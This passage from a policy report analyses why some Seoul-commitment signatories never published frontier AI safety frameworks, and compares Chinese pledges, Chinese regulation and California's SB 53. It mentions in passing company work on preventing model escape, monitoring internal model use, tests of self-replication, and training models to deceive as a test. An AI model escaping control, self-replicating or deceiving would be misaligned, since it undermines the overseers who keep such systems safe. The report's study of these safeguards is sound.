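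If the lead author is right, the norm was always weaker than the number of frameworks suggested, because Anthropic, its first adopter, was never fully committed. If the critic is right, the norm lost a committed adopter in February 2026. Either way, Anthropic's strictest promise now depends partly on companies that have made no such promise.

Recent calls for a pause include the same condition. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. No company offered to stop first. The Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. A single large Chinese developer could therefore block all three.

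### Whether a few leading firms are enough

These clauses allow companies to relax their commitments but do not require it. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development on its own. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It accepted "great cost and delays" for the new security measures, and estimated that monitoring its models took about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored work itself. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was also holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model met its safety standards.

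OpenAI paused without waiting for Z.ai or DeepSeek to do the same, but it was responding to dangers in its own laboratories, including the attack on Hugging Face. Preventing its models from escaping protects people whatever other companies do, while blocking a customer from using a model to write malware protects them less if the customer can get a similar model elsewhere. The pause is therefore good evidence that a leading company will control accidents without waiting for its rivals, but weaker evidence that it will keep costly restrictions on misuse once an open-weight model offers the same help.

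Adoption by a few leading firms is arguably still enough while other developers lag behind them. The leading firms' models gain dangerous abilities first, and a delay of several months gives others time to prepare. If software makers have already fixed the flaws that Mythos found when a comparable open-weight model arrives, people who download that model cannot exploit them on updated computers. The norm would then reduce risk even though Moonshot and DeepSeek had not adopted it.

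The leading firms and the American government can also affect how long the delay lasts. Many people believe that Chinese companies have progressed quickly through distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, though several of those companies deny it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and that tighter American rules on renting out chips have reportedly led Z.ai to postpone releases. In its nine-month estimate, Tom's Hardware assumes that such measures work. Raschka's later figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that they had not yet slowed every Chinese developer.

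The land-mine ban spread without the United States. By that precedent, adoption by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta might be enough for frontier safety frameworks to spread.

But the landmine precedent is more helpful for understanding how a norm spreads than whether it achieves its purpose. When a country like Mozambique stops laying mines, fewer people there step on them, even if the United States keeps its mines in Korea. With AI, however, one company's open-weight release can undo another's restraint, because people anywhere can download the model and use it for what the other company refused to help with.

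Unlike a country's decision to give up mines, a closed model's safeguards against misuse may protect people for only six months, because their benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up. Relying on the leading developers therefore works only if defenders use each delay before it ends, and they would have to do so again with every new generation of models.

Holdouts have weakened even the land-mine ban. The five countries that began to withdraw in 2025 all border Russia, which never joined. They had accepted the norm for years before deciding that it was too risky to keep following it next to a neighbour that did not.

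## Signatories that never published a framework

In December 2025, METR listed six signatories without a safety framework, besides IBM and Samsung, which published other documents instead. The six were Mistral AI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute.

In a June 2026 copy of its framework comparison, METR still counted twelve adopters, though it may have missed a document from one of the less prominent companies. The evidence is stronger for Mistral and Z.ai because the Future of Life Institute examined both individually in 2026.

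### Z.ai

Z.ai admits that it has no published framework. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, or that wanted to do something equivalent, how far they had got. Z.ai chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute wrote that answer, so "yet" is not a promise by Z.ai to publish one. Z.ai could have skipped the question, and the institute said on the form that it planned to publish the answers.

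Z.ai's other answers describe a good deal of safety work inside the company.

| Subject | What Z.ai told the institute |
|---|---|
| Safety staff | A Safety Center with more than ten technical staff works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting round safeguards |
| Warning the authorities | A written policy requires Z.ai to tell a regulator promptly if tests show that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk |
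| Models used inside the company | Formal risk management covers cyberattacks, AI research, scheming and models' awareness of their situation, with looser requirements than for public release |
| Monitoring of internal use | Z.ai keeps all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal activity and can edit suspicious outputs as they appear |
| Emergencies | Z.ai has tested its ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, held a live drill in the past year and set up a 24-hour line to government agencies |
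| Training a model to be dangerous, as a test | Z.ai has done this for deception and autonomy |
| Keeping human-level AI under control | Z.ai has a plan but has not published it |

These answers cover much of what a framework would contain. The survey defined an unacceptable risk as one that bars a model's release under the company's own framework, so Z.ai's answer about warning the authorities suggests that it has such a limit internally. Z.ai claims to do more here than OpenAI, which has published a framework but told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

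Outsiders cannot verify the answers, and some are less reassuring from a company that releases open weights. Z.ai can replace a model on its own service within 12 hours, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Users can also train their copies to do dangerous things, so it is especially important for Z.ai to test what such training could achieve. Z.ai did not report running this test for biological weapons or cyberattacks, while OpenAI ran it for both on its open-weight model.

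Z.ai's safety work also seems to focus on how people misuse today's products. The Future of Life Institute counted 46 pieces of technical research on extreme risks published since 2023 by Anthropic, four by Alibaba and none by Z.ai. Its panel still ranked Z.ai fifth of nine companies for overall safety, two places above xAI, which has a framework. Reviewers attributed much of Z.ai's rating to Chinese regulation.

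Z.ai did not tell the institute why it had no framework. It said it keeps its plan for controlling human-level AI private because the field is developing rapidly and the solutions are still uncertain. Z.ai may think the same about a safety framework. That would be a poor excuse, because the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, and twelve other companies published frameworks despite the same uncertainty.

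### Mistral

Mistral has disclosed much less about safety, and the missing framework is one of several gaps. It did not answer the survey, and the Future of Life Institute found no public plan for monitoring its models inside the company, no policy on reporting serious incidents to governments and no research on extreme risks. The panel put Mistral last of the nine companies, with 0.33 points on a scale that runs to 4.3.

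Mistral AI does make public promises about some harms. Its website says the company will respond to child-safety risks and try to explain what it has done to prevent people from using its models to sexually exploit children.

Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" in interview remarks collected by the Future of Life Institute. He said the biggest risk in the near future was AI's influence on how people think and vote. He believes some large companies exaggerate the dangers to win regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. He has also said there is little scientific evidence for existential risk, including for the claim that language models can help people make biological weapons.

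If Mensch believes this, he may think a safety framework would help his larger rivals. But his remarks are about the risks and his rivals' motives, and in them he does not mention the promise his company made at Seoul.

Mistral may also have a framework that the public has never seen. It signed all of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whereas xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code requires developers of models that pose a systemic risk to give regulators a safety framework. It is unclear whether any of Mistral's models fall into that category, or whether the company has submitted a framework. If it has, it broke only its promise to publish one, and regulators could hold it to its thresholds in a way that customers, researchers and rivals could not.

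### MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute

There is little evidence about why the other four companies never published a framework. METR recorded that they had not but gave no reasons, so its list does not distinguish a company that decided against publishing from one that started a draft and abandoned it. The companies' circumstances offer a few clues.

MiniMax and 01.AI signed too late to write a framework before the Paris summit, and they still had none in December. Signing late does not explain the longer delay, since NVIDIA signed just as late and published a framework by the end of March.

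Inflection AI had already changed course when it signed. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff. The company may have thought it would have no frontier models for a framework to cover, but then it is odd that it signed.

The Technology Innovation Institute never published a framework, but G42, the other signatory from the United Arab Emirates, published one around the Paris deadline, so conditions in the country do not easily explain the institute's failure to publish. The reason may be the institute's pledge to release its models openly, since an honest framework would have to include conditions under which it would not do so.

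### Whether the companies had left or fallen behind the frontier

A company that had stopped building frontier models, or had never built one, could argue that it had nothing to cover in the safety framework the Seoul commitments called for.

Z.ai can't credibly argue that its models are too weak to need a framework when it advertises them as close to the frontier. In February 2026 it released GLM-5 and said that the model closely matched Claude Opus 4.5 at real-world programming, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026). Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. The comparison is Z.ai's own and covers only programming. But the American government also took Z.ai's models seriously enough that CAISI, its centre for testing AI models, assessed the later GLM-5.2 and compared it with earlier frontier models from the United States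 and China.

The argument would apply better to Mistral, which the Future of Life Institute may have included in the index partly to represent Europe. The other four companies' absence from the index is only weak evidence that they trailed the leaders in 2026, because Moonshot AI is also missing.

Even a company that really was behind the frontier could have kept the promise. NVIDIA published a framework although it says it is not developing frontier models. METR has written an example framework for developers that have not reached the frontier, and offers to help companies write their own. A trailing company could have used that example to say which abilities it would test for and what it would do if a future model had them. Writing a short document of this kind would have taken little effort and met the deadline.

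### Whether national rules took the place of a framework

None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, so something about operating in China may have discouraged them. They may have seen no need for one because they already had to satisfy Chinese regulators.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes what those regulators require. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative model able to influence opinion has had to register it and pass a security assessment before release. The company must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A national standard from April 2025 gives detailed specifications for 31 categories of risk, including harmful content and unreliable service.

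These rules are in some ways stricter than the Seoul commitments, because an authority, rather than the company, decides whether a model passes review before release. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. Official guidance discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks, which would be unnecessary if the existing rules already served the same purpose.

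The timing also counts against this explanation. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments nine months after the Chinese rules took effect, so it knew about those rules when it promised to publish a framework. It has since signed the Chinese industry's safety commitments, but those do not replace the earlier promise.

National rules may better explain why Z.ai keeps its safety work private. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it would warn a regulator about an unacceptable risk, but did not choose the option of also telling the public. A company used to answering to officials may see little point in publishing its thresholds. Reviewers criticised this attitude, saying that relying entirely on government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" about the dangers of very advanced AI.

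The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, almost six months after the Paris summit, so Mistral could not have relied on them when it missed the deadline. They may have given Mistral a reason not to publish a framework later, because regulators presume that a company following the EU's code of practice complies with the AI Act, and a voluntary framework does not offer that benefit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the presumption a strong incentive to sign the code. Mensch has described the Act as far from ideal but workable.

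### Whether leaders' doubts explain it

Mensch already had his doubts when Mistral signed. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Business Insider reported his view that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, was like a religion. These doubts are the most obvious explanation for Mistral's failure to publish, but they did not stop the company from promising to do so. They may have made it less willing to spend time on keeping the promise.

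Meta's behaviour suggests that leaders' beliefs matter less than one might expect. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun were the strongest opponents of existential-risk concerns at any major company, yet Meta published its framework a week before the deadline.

Z.ai has not published a framework, although its chief executive, Zhang Peng, has publicly supported strict limits on AI development. In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. According to the institute, nobody from the leadership of the other eight companies in the index signed it. That account deserves a little caution because the statement was the institute's own, but Zhang's support makes it hard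 to argue that Z.ai has no framework because its leaders dismiss the risks. In December 2025, the institute noted that leaders at Z.ai, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had begun to speak more explicitly about existential risk, but that none of these companies had produced a quantitative safety plan in response.

### What breaking the promise cost

Z.ai suffered no obvious commercial harm from breaking its promise, though investors might have valued it more highly with a framework. On 8 January 2026, eleven months after the deadline, it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, in Hong Kong. CAISI puts its value at the time at $7 billion and reports that the company later announced plans to list in Shanghai too.

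The absence of a penalty made it possible for all six to break the promise, but it does not explain why they did, since the twelve companies that kept it faced no penalty either. The two groups may have differed in how much they stood to gain from publishing. Anthropic had built much of its reputation on safety, and large American companies could expect attention from officials and journalists in Paris. MiniMax and 01.AI had less of an audience abroad, and a Chinese developer that published would have been the first in its country to do so. A smaller benefit would explain why Z.ai and Mistral behaved the same way despite their very different views of the risks. This is an inference from their behavior, as neither has described its decision in these terms.

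Mistral probably didn't publish a framework both because it doubted the risks and because there was no penalty for not publishing. Habit and the priorities of Chinese regulators seem more likely than doubt to explain why Z.ai didn't publish one. There is too little evidence to choose an explanation for the other four signatories.

### Criticism and excuses

The clearest criticism of these companies has come from non-profits. The Future of Life Institute told Z.ai and Mistral to publish a full framework, and its reviewers complained that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks. The institute also pointed out that Europe leads in regulating AI safety, while Europe's top AI company came last in the ranking.

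Governments may have been less interested in the Seoul commitments because they had other ways to learn about these companies. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it directly. It set out to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, not whether Z.ai had kept its Seoul commitment. European regulators can ask Mistral for documents under the AI Act. Britain and South Korea, which announced the commitments, have no comparable power over a company in Beijing or Paris. They could have named the companies that failed to publish a framework, but the Seoul text did not require them to, and complaining publicly would have drawn attention to the weakness of their own agreement.

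Other signatories had little reason to complain either. OpenAI and Anthropic can relax some of their own promises if a rival is careless, so both can respond to a holdout without applying the pressure that drives a norm cascade.

Excuses would also be a sign of a norm, as they were when the United States explained its position on land mines. Of the six, Z.ai came closest to offering an excuse. It acknowledged to the institute that it had no framework, and did not claim that the promise no longer applied or that its models were too weak. But it gave no justification, and it was only responding to a question.

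Mensch's remarks are even less consistent with a norm. He disputes the danger that frameworks are meant to address and questions the motives of those who warn about it, whereas a company that accepted the standard but could not meet it might cite a lack of staff or time. Mistral also did not answer the survey, which would have been an easy way to explain itself.

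## Developers that never signed

DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so neither broke a promise by having no safety framework. They may have had the chance to sign. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu agreed. Seven months after the summit, DeepSeek, Alibaba and fifteen other Chinese companies signed a similar pledge at home. Whether these companies are outside the norm depends on how closely that pledge and related Chinese rules resemble a safety framework.

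### Which developers have no known framework

| Developer | Evidence | Date of evidence | Signed the Chinese pledge in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Future of Life Institute found no framework | 3 June 2026 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Future of Life Institute found no framework | 3 June 2026 | Yes |
| ByteDance | Not among METR's adopters | December 2025 | Yes, through its subsidiary Volcano Engine |
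| Tencent | Not among METR's adopters | December 2025 | Yes |
| Baidu | Not among METR's adopters | December 2025 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Not among METR's adopters | December 2025 | No |
| Xiaomi | Not among METR's adopters | December 2025 | No |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI | Not among METR's adopters | December 2025 | No (American companies) |

The institute examined DeepSeek and Alibaba and told each to publish a framework, which is good evidence that neither had published one. Either company may still have an internal framework.

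No framework has turned up for the other companies, though some may have one. METR built its original list around the Seoul commitments, and all twelve adopters on it are signatories. METR could easily have missed a framework from a company that never signed, especially one published only in Chinese. It still counted twelve adopters in June 2026.

Moonshot, which signed neither pledge, is the most important of these uncertain cases. Lawfare cites a joint American and British evaluation that put Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 about six months behind the American frontier.

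The newer Western laboratories are harder to classify. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab did not exist when the first sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, though they could have joined later, as NVIDIA did. They are holdouts only if they have trained advanced models, and METR's list does not show whether they have. Young companies can sign, as xAI and Mistral did when both were about a year old.

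### The pledge that Chinese companies made instead

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, released the Chinese pledge in December 2024. An English copy of the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists seventeen signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei and DeepSeek, as well as companies whose main business is not AI, such as China Mobile.

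Fourteen of the seventeen developers that signed the Chinese pledge did not sign the Seoul commitments. Of the other three, Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments before the pledge, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed them two months after it.

Adding those fourteen to the twenty Seoul signatories gives a group of 34, of which the twelve adopters make up 35 per cent. Including Moonshot and Xiaomi lowers the share to exactly one-third, and one more developer without a framework would take it below that. The group is crude, but it shows how much the claim that a third have adopted a framework depends on leaving out companies that never promised to adopt one.

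The two pledges overlap in many places and differ most on what happens when a model becomes dangerous.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Have specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses before each release or update, and test its reasoning and its use in fields such as health care and finance |
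| Limits | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | Set "realistic safety risk baselines", with no mention of severe risks |
| When a model reaches a limit | Follow a process written in advance, and do not develop or deploy the model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Outline how the company identifies and reduces risks, with no promise to hold back a model |
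| Open-source models | No separate promise | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect training and user data, simulate attacks on the company's systems and prepare for incidents |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources inside the company | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialist teams |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework by the Paris deadline | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limitations and risks, with no deadline |

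Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one because the wording is similar and in places identical. He also describes a pattern in which China starts its own project shortly before joining an international one. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the declaration at the 2023 Bletchley summit.

The Chinese commitments leave out the red lines, the central part of the Seoul text. A company could therefore keep every Chinese commitment without publishing a threshold or considering whether to withhold a model. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while the government was relying on AI to strengthen the economy. The Chinese pledge goes further than Seoul on open-source models, which is useful because DeepSeek and Alibaba release open weights, but each company decides which measures are appropriate.

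The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety, released a revised version of the pledge on 26 July 2025. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) added promises to cooperate internationally, to study how people could misuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent such misuse in high-risk situations. The promises on misuse brought the pledge closer to the Seoul commitments. But it moved further from them on loss of control, because it no longer mentions the "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots that the companies had promised to examine in 2024.

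It is unclear who signed the revision. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, write that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent, while Zhang and colleagues report that five companies joined that had not signed the first version. A reader's comment under the article objects that the revision was only a plan for later work and that no company had yet signed it. The published text does not list signatories, so DeepSeek's reported absence is weak evidence that it had lost interest.

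### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which appeared in the same month, is much closer to a Western safety framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China.

The framework has yellow lines, which give early warning, and red lines, which mark unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a model approaches a yellow line, the developer should strengthen its protections and add oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model. A model crosses one red line in biology if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework's tests for this include WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology. It also recommends predicting a model's abilities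 before training begins.

The two organisations then applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models. For each risk, they considered where people would use the model, who or what posed the threat, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. According to Elmgren and colleagues, the laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, software from the British government's AI safety institute. The exercise has continued. The February 2026 edition of the technical report on the results, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, includes tests of whether models can replicate themselves.

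Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, so one could count it as a thirteenth adopter and the first that never signed at Seoul. The main objection to counting it is that it offered the framework as an example for other developers to adopt. None of the Chinese companies in the table above is known to have adopted it.

### National guidance on severe risks

Chinese companies must register public models and pass a security assessment before release, but those rules mainly concern content. Severe risks appear instead in guidance, most importantly the AI Safety Governance Framework from China's computer emergency response centre and TC260, a national standards committee. The framework's second version, from September 2025, warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

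SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that version 2.0 of the framework grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. TC260 was also drafting a national standard for grading AI applications. The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that it could preview technical standards and possibly regulation, since China's most powerful internet regulator guided the work. A third version had appeared by September 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

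Companies that publish no framework may still help write safety standards. CSET's translation of a Chinese safety standard for generative AI lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu among the organisations that drafted the standard.

Severe risks raised in official drafts have not always appeared in the final rules. A February 2024 draft of the basic security requirements for generative AI told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues list none of these risks among the subjects of the final April 2025 standard, but they cite the draft as a precedent that regulators could build on.

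### What Zhang and colleagues propose

China divides its response to emergencies such as earthquakes into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety frameworks would supply much of the prevention and monitoring for AI. In their view, China lacks any requirement to test for catastrophic risks before release or to decide in advance which safeguards a more capable model would need.

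They propose two additions to the existing registration process:

- The developer would have to maintain a safety framework. At a minimum it would name several dangerous abilities beyond those of the current model, and the extra safeguards planned for each.
- The model would have to pass tests for catastrophic risk. A regulator might require Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, for example, and have developers report the results.

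Regulators could let developers choose their own thresholds, as California does, or specify the safeguards themselves. Either way, a company that failed to comply could lose permission to offer its model to the public, a penalty the Seoul commitments never had.

Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause as a reason to require frameworks by law. They acknowledge that their scheme would rely partly on companies auditing themselves, which could lead to underreporting, and that government-led requirements could become rigid. Frameworks would also do little about dangers nobody had foreseen.

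One senior legal scholar in China has argued that the state should go further and give the central government authority to pause the development or deployment of AI systems that pose existential risks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

### Outside the norm or following it in another form

The simplest reading is that the norm does not cover DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others, which never promised a framework and have not published one. Every company on METR's list that adopted a framework also signed at Seoul, although Magic published its framework before signing. If the norm were spreading by example, it should by now have reached a few developers that made no promise.

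Elmgren and colleagues offer some support for a different reading, that the norm is spreading through Chinese institutions. They see good practice spreading through "locally grown institutions" without a global agreement. The Chinese pledge borrowed from the Seoul commitments, and Shanghai AI Laboratory borrowed methods from Britain and the United States. Counting published company frameworks would not capture this spread.

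Both readings fit a pledge full of general promises. They imply different behavior by the companies, so three kinds of evidence would help to tell them apart.

If Chinese companies follow the norm in another form, some should have published thresholds for the dangerous capabilities that would make them act, even if only in a model's technical report or a filing with the industry alliance. Shanghai AI Laboratory has done this, but no example from DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu has come to light. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents, which found that Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted it.

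Developers that never signed do more testing than a count of frameworks would suggest. DeepSeek has tested its models internally for frontier risks, according to an unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025). The tests reportedly covered self-replication and cyberattacks, but DeepSeek did not publish the results. Of thirteen Chinese developers that Concordia AI surveyed, only three had published any results from risk evaluations.

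Outsiders also test these companies' models. CAICT, the state-affiliated institute that announced the 2024 pledge, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for the safety of the code they write. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT rated nine medium risk and two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could obtain complete code for an attack, which is close to what Western frameworks measure. CAICT did not name the models in most of the results it reported. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes a separate platform, run by Concordia AI, that tracks 15 developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. These tests inform the public about the models but don't commit any developer to act on the results.

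The reader who criticised Elmgren and colleagues also wrote that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they carried out the first pledge. If so, the companies are more open than their critics acknowledge. But the disclosures would be evidence of the norm only if they covered severe risks, and the survey result suggests that few do.

Withholding or restricting a release would be the most convincing evidence, because the company gives something up by doing it. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter point to two possible cases from late 2026: a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September and Kimi curbing cyber offence in October. If either company acted because its model had reached a limit set beforehand, it was doing what a safety framework is meant to ensure. It may instead have been responding to the government, since the October issue was mainly about China's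 new export controls on AI.

The vocabulary of safety frameworks and some of their testing methods appear to have reached China, but companies there have not adopted the central practice of stating publicly what would make them stop. A count of frameworks therefore understates how much testing is done in China, but probably reflects the companies' commitments accurately.

### Whether a Western document is a fair test

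In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely reflected "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". The grades support this. All three companies did best on current harms, which include unsafe answers and privacy and which Chinese rules cover in the most detail. Alibaba and Z.ai received a C- in that category and DeepSeek a D-. All three received an F for assessing dangerous capabilities and another for existential safety, two areas that those rules barely cover.

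Regulation alone cannot explain the grades, because DeepSeek failed overall while Alibaba, under the same rules, received a D-. The institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to pursue the wrong goals.

There is a reasonable case against judging these companies by whether they have published a framework. American companies wrote theirs when no law required them to, so the frameworks had to substitute for a regulator. Chinese companies already answer to officials who can block a model's release. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged part of this problem in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), where it gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades but added a caveat about how it scores companies.

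Like Z.ai, Alibaba ranked above xAI for overall safety in 2026 despite having no framework. Restrictions on access to computing power can leave laboratories with less of it for testing, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

This case would be stronger if Chinese regulators were checking for the same dangers. The Asia Society found in the summer of 2026 that the regulators still focused mainly on political content and information security, and that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor quoted by ChinAI, says the country's frontier AI rules do not require regular adversarial testing and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". That may be changing. China's AI regulator has flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, according to a headline in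 Concordia AI's September 2026 newsletter.

The objection that safety frameworks follow a Western format is correct, but it is less persuasive as an objection to their content. Shanghai AI Laboratory has shown that a Chinese institution can set thresholds for severe risks and say what should happen when a model crosses them. A company could do the same in a confidential filing to a regulator, which could control the risk as well as a public framework would, provided that officials checked it. As of June 2026, Chinese law did not require companies to submit such a filing.

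## Peer pressure or law as the cause of later adoption

California and the European Union now require some developers to write a safety framework, while China does not require developers to file one. The European rules took effect in August 2025, and regulators gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's rule took effect in January 2026. Much of what developers have published since the Paris deadline appeared around these dates, so it is hard to tell how much they were responding to the law and how much to one another.

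METR counted twelve adopters in total in both March 2025 and June 2026, so there are few new adoptions for peer pressure or law to explain. Later adoption has mostly meant that existing adopters wrote fuller frameworks, while the holdouts still have none.

### Pressure without a law

Non-profits have tracked and rated developers' frameworks since 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI gives several reasons why this might lead companies to improve their frameworks. When one company commits to a measure, its rivals find it harder to call the same measure impractical. A poor rating may also make it harder for a company to hire people or maintain good relations with regulators. SaferAI suggested improvements for every company on each of its 65 criteria, so a company that wanted a better framework would know what to change.

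These are reasons to expect an effect, but no company is known to have cited a rating or tracker as its reason for publishing or revising a framework. G42 comes closest to a documented case of outside influence, because SaferAI helped write its framework, but the company had already promised to publish one.

Pressure from raters may have influenced Meta, which published a fuller framework in April 2026 and rose in the next AI Safety Index. Meta also answered the index's survey, so it evidently pays some attention to the raters. But if it was trying to satisfy the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, it left out two of the main things the institute wanted. The institute still had to ask for measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework.

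xAI moved in the opposite direction from the one raters recommend. It removed its last numerical thresholds in June 2026, when both SaferAI and the institute favoured measurable ones.

The survey responses also suggest that ratings have the most influence on companies that already disclose a lot, since a company that ignores the survey probably doesn't worry much about its grade. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and all except Z.ai have a framework. Of the four companies that did not answer, only xAI has one.

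Customers and investors could apply more pressure than a non-profit, but few seem to have done so. Businesses sent a growing share of their OpenRouter traffic to Chinese models, most of whose developers have no framework, and Z.ai listed its shares without one. Investors do have reason to care about lawsuits, but pressure of this kind depends on the law. Duball's article for the privacy association IAPP, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

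Six of the twelve adopters belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and their frameworks score better than the others. But Microsoft, which helped found the forum in 2023, published its framework only two days before the Paris summit, the deadline agreed in Seoul. Membership may have helped Microsoft write its framework, but the deadline better explains when it published.

### What California requires

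Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

A company becomes a frontier developer under the law when it begins to train a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that those with annual gross revenue above $500 million are large frontier developers and must publish more.

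| Company | What it must publish |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | A report on the model, with its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions |
| Large frontier developer | The same report, with the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators, and a safety framework |

The details of the reports come from Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, a Californian news site, a large developer must write a framework, put it into practice and publish it conspicuously on its website. ZwillGen (2025), also a law firm, adds that the company must update the framework every year, report its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and protect whistleblowers.

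The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition is close to what the Seoul commitments call a severe risk, but it adds numerical thresholds.

The law also sets a penalty, which the Seoul commitments did not. SaferAI reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. For a company just above the revenue limit, one fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

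Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks may encourage them to promise less. The state can more easily prove that a company exceeded a numerical limit than that it broke a promise to keep risks "acceptable". xAI dropped its numerical thresholds five months after the law took effect. The law would have given it a reason to do so, but there is no evidence that it acted for that reason.

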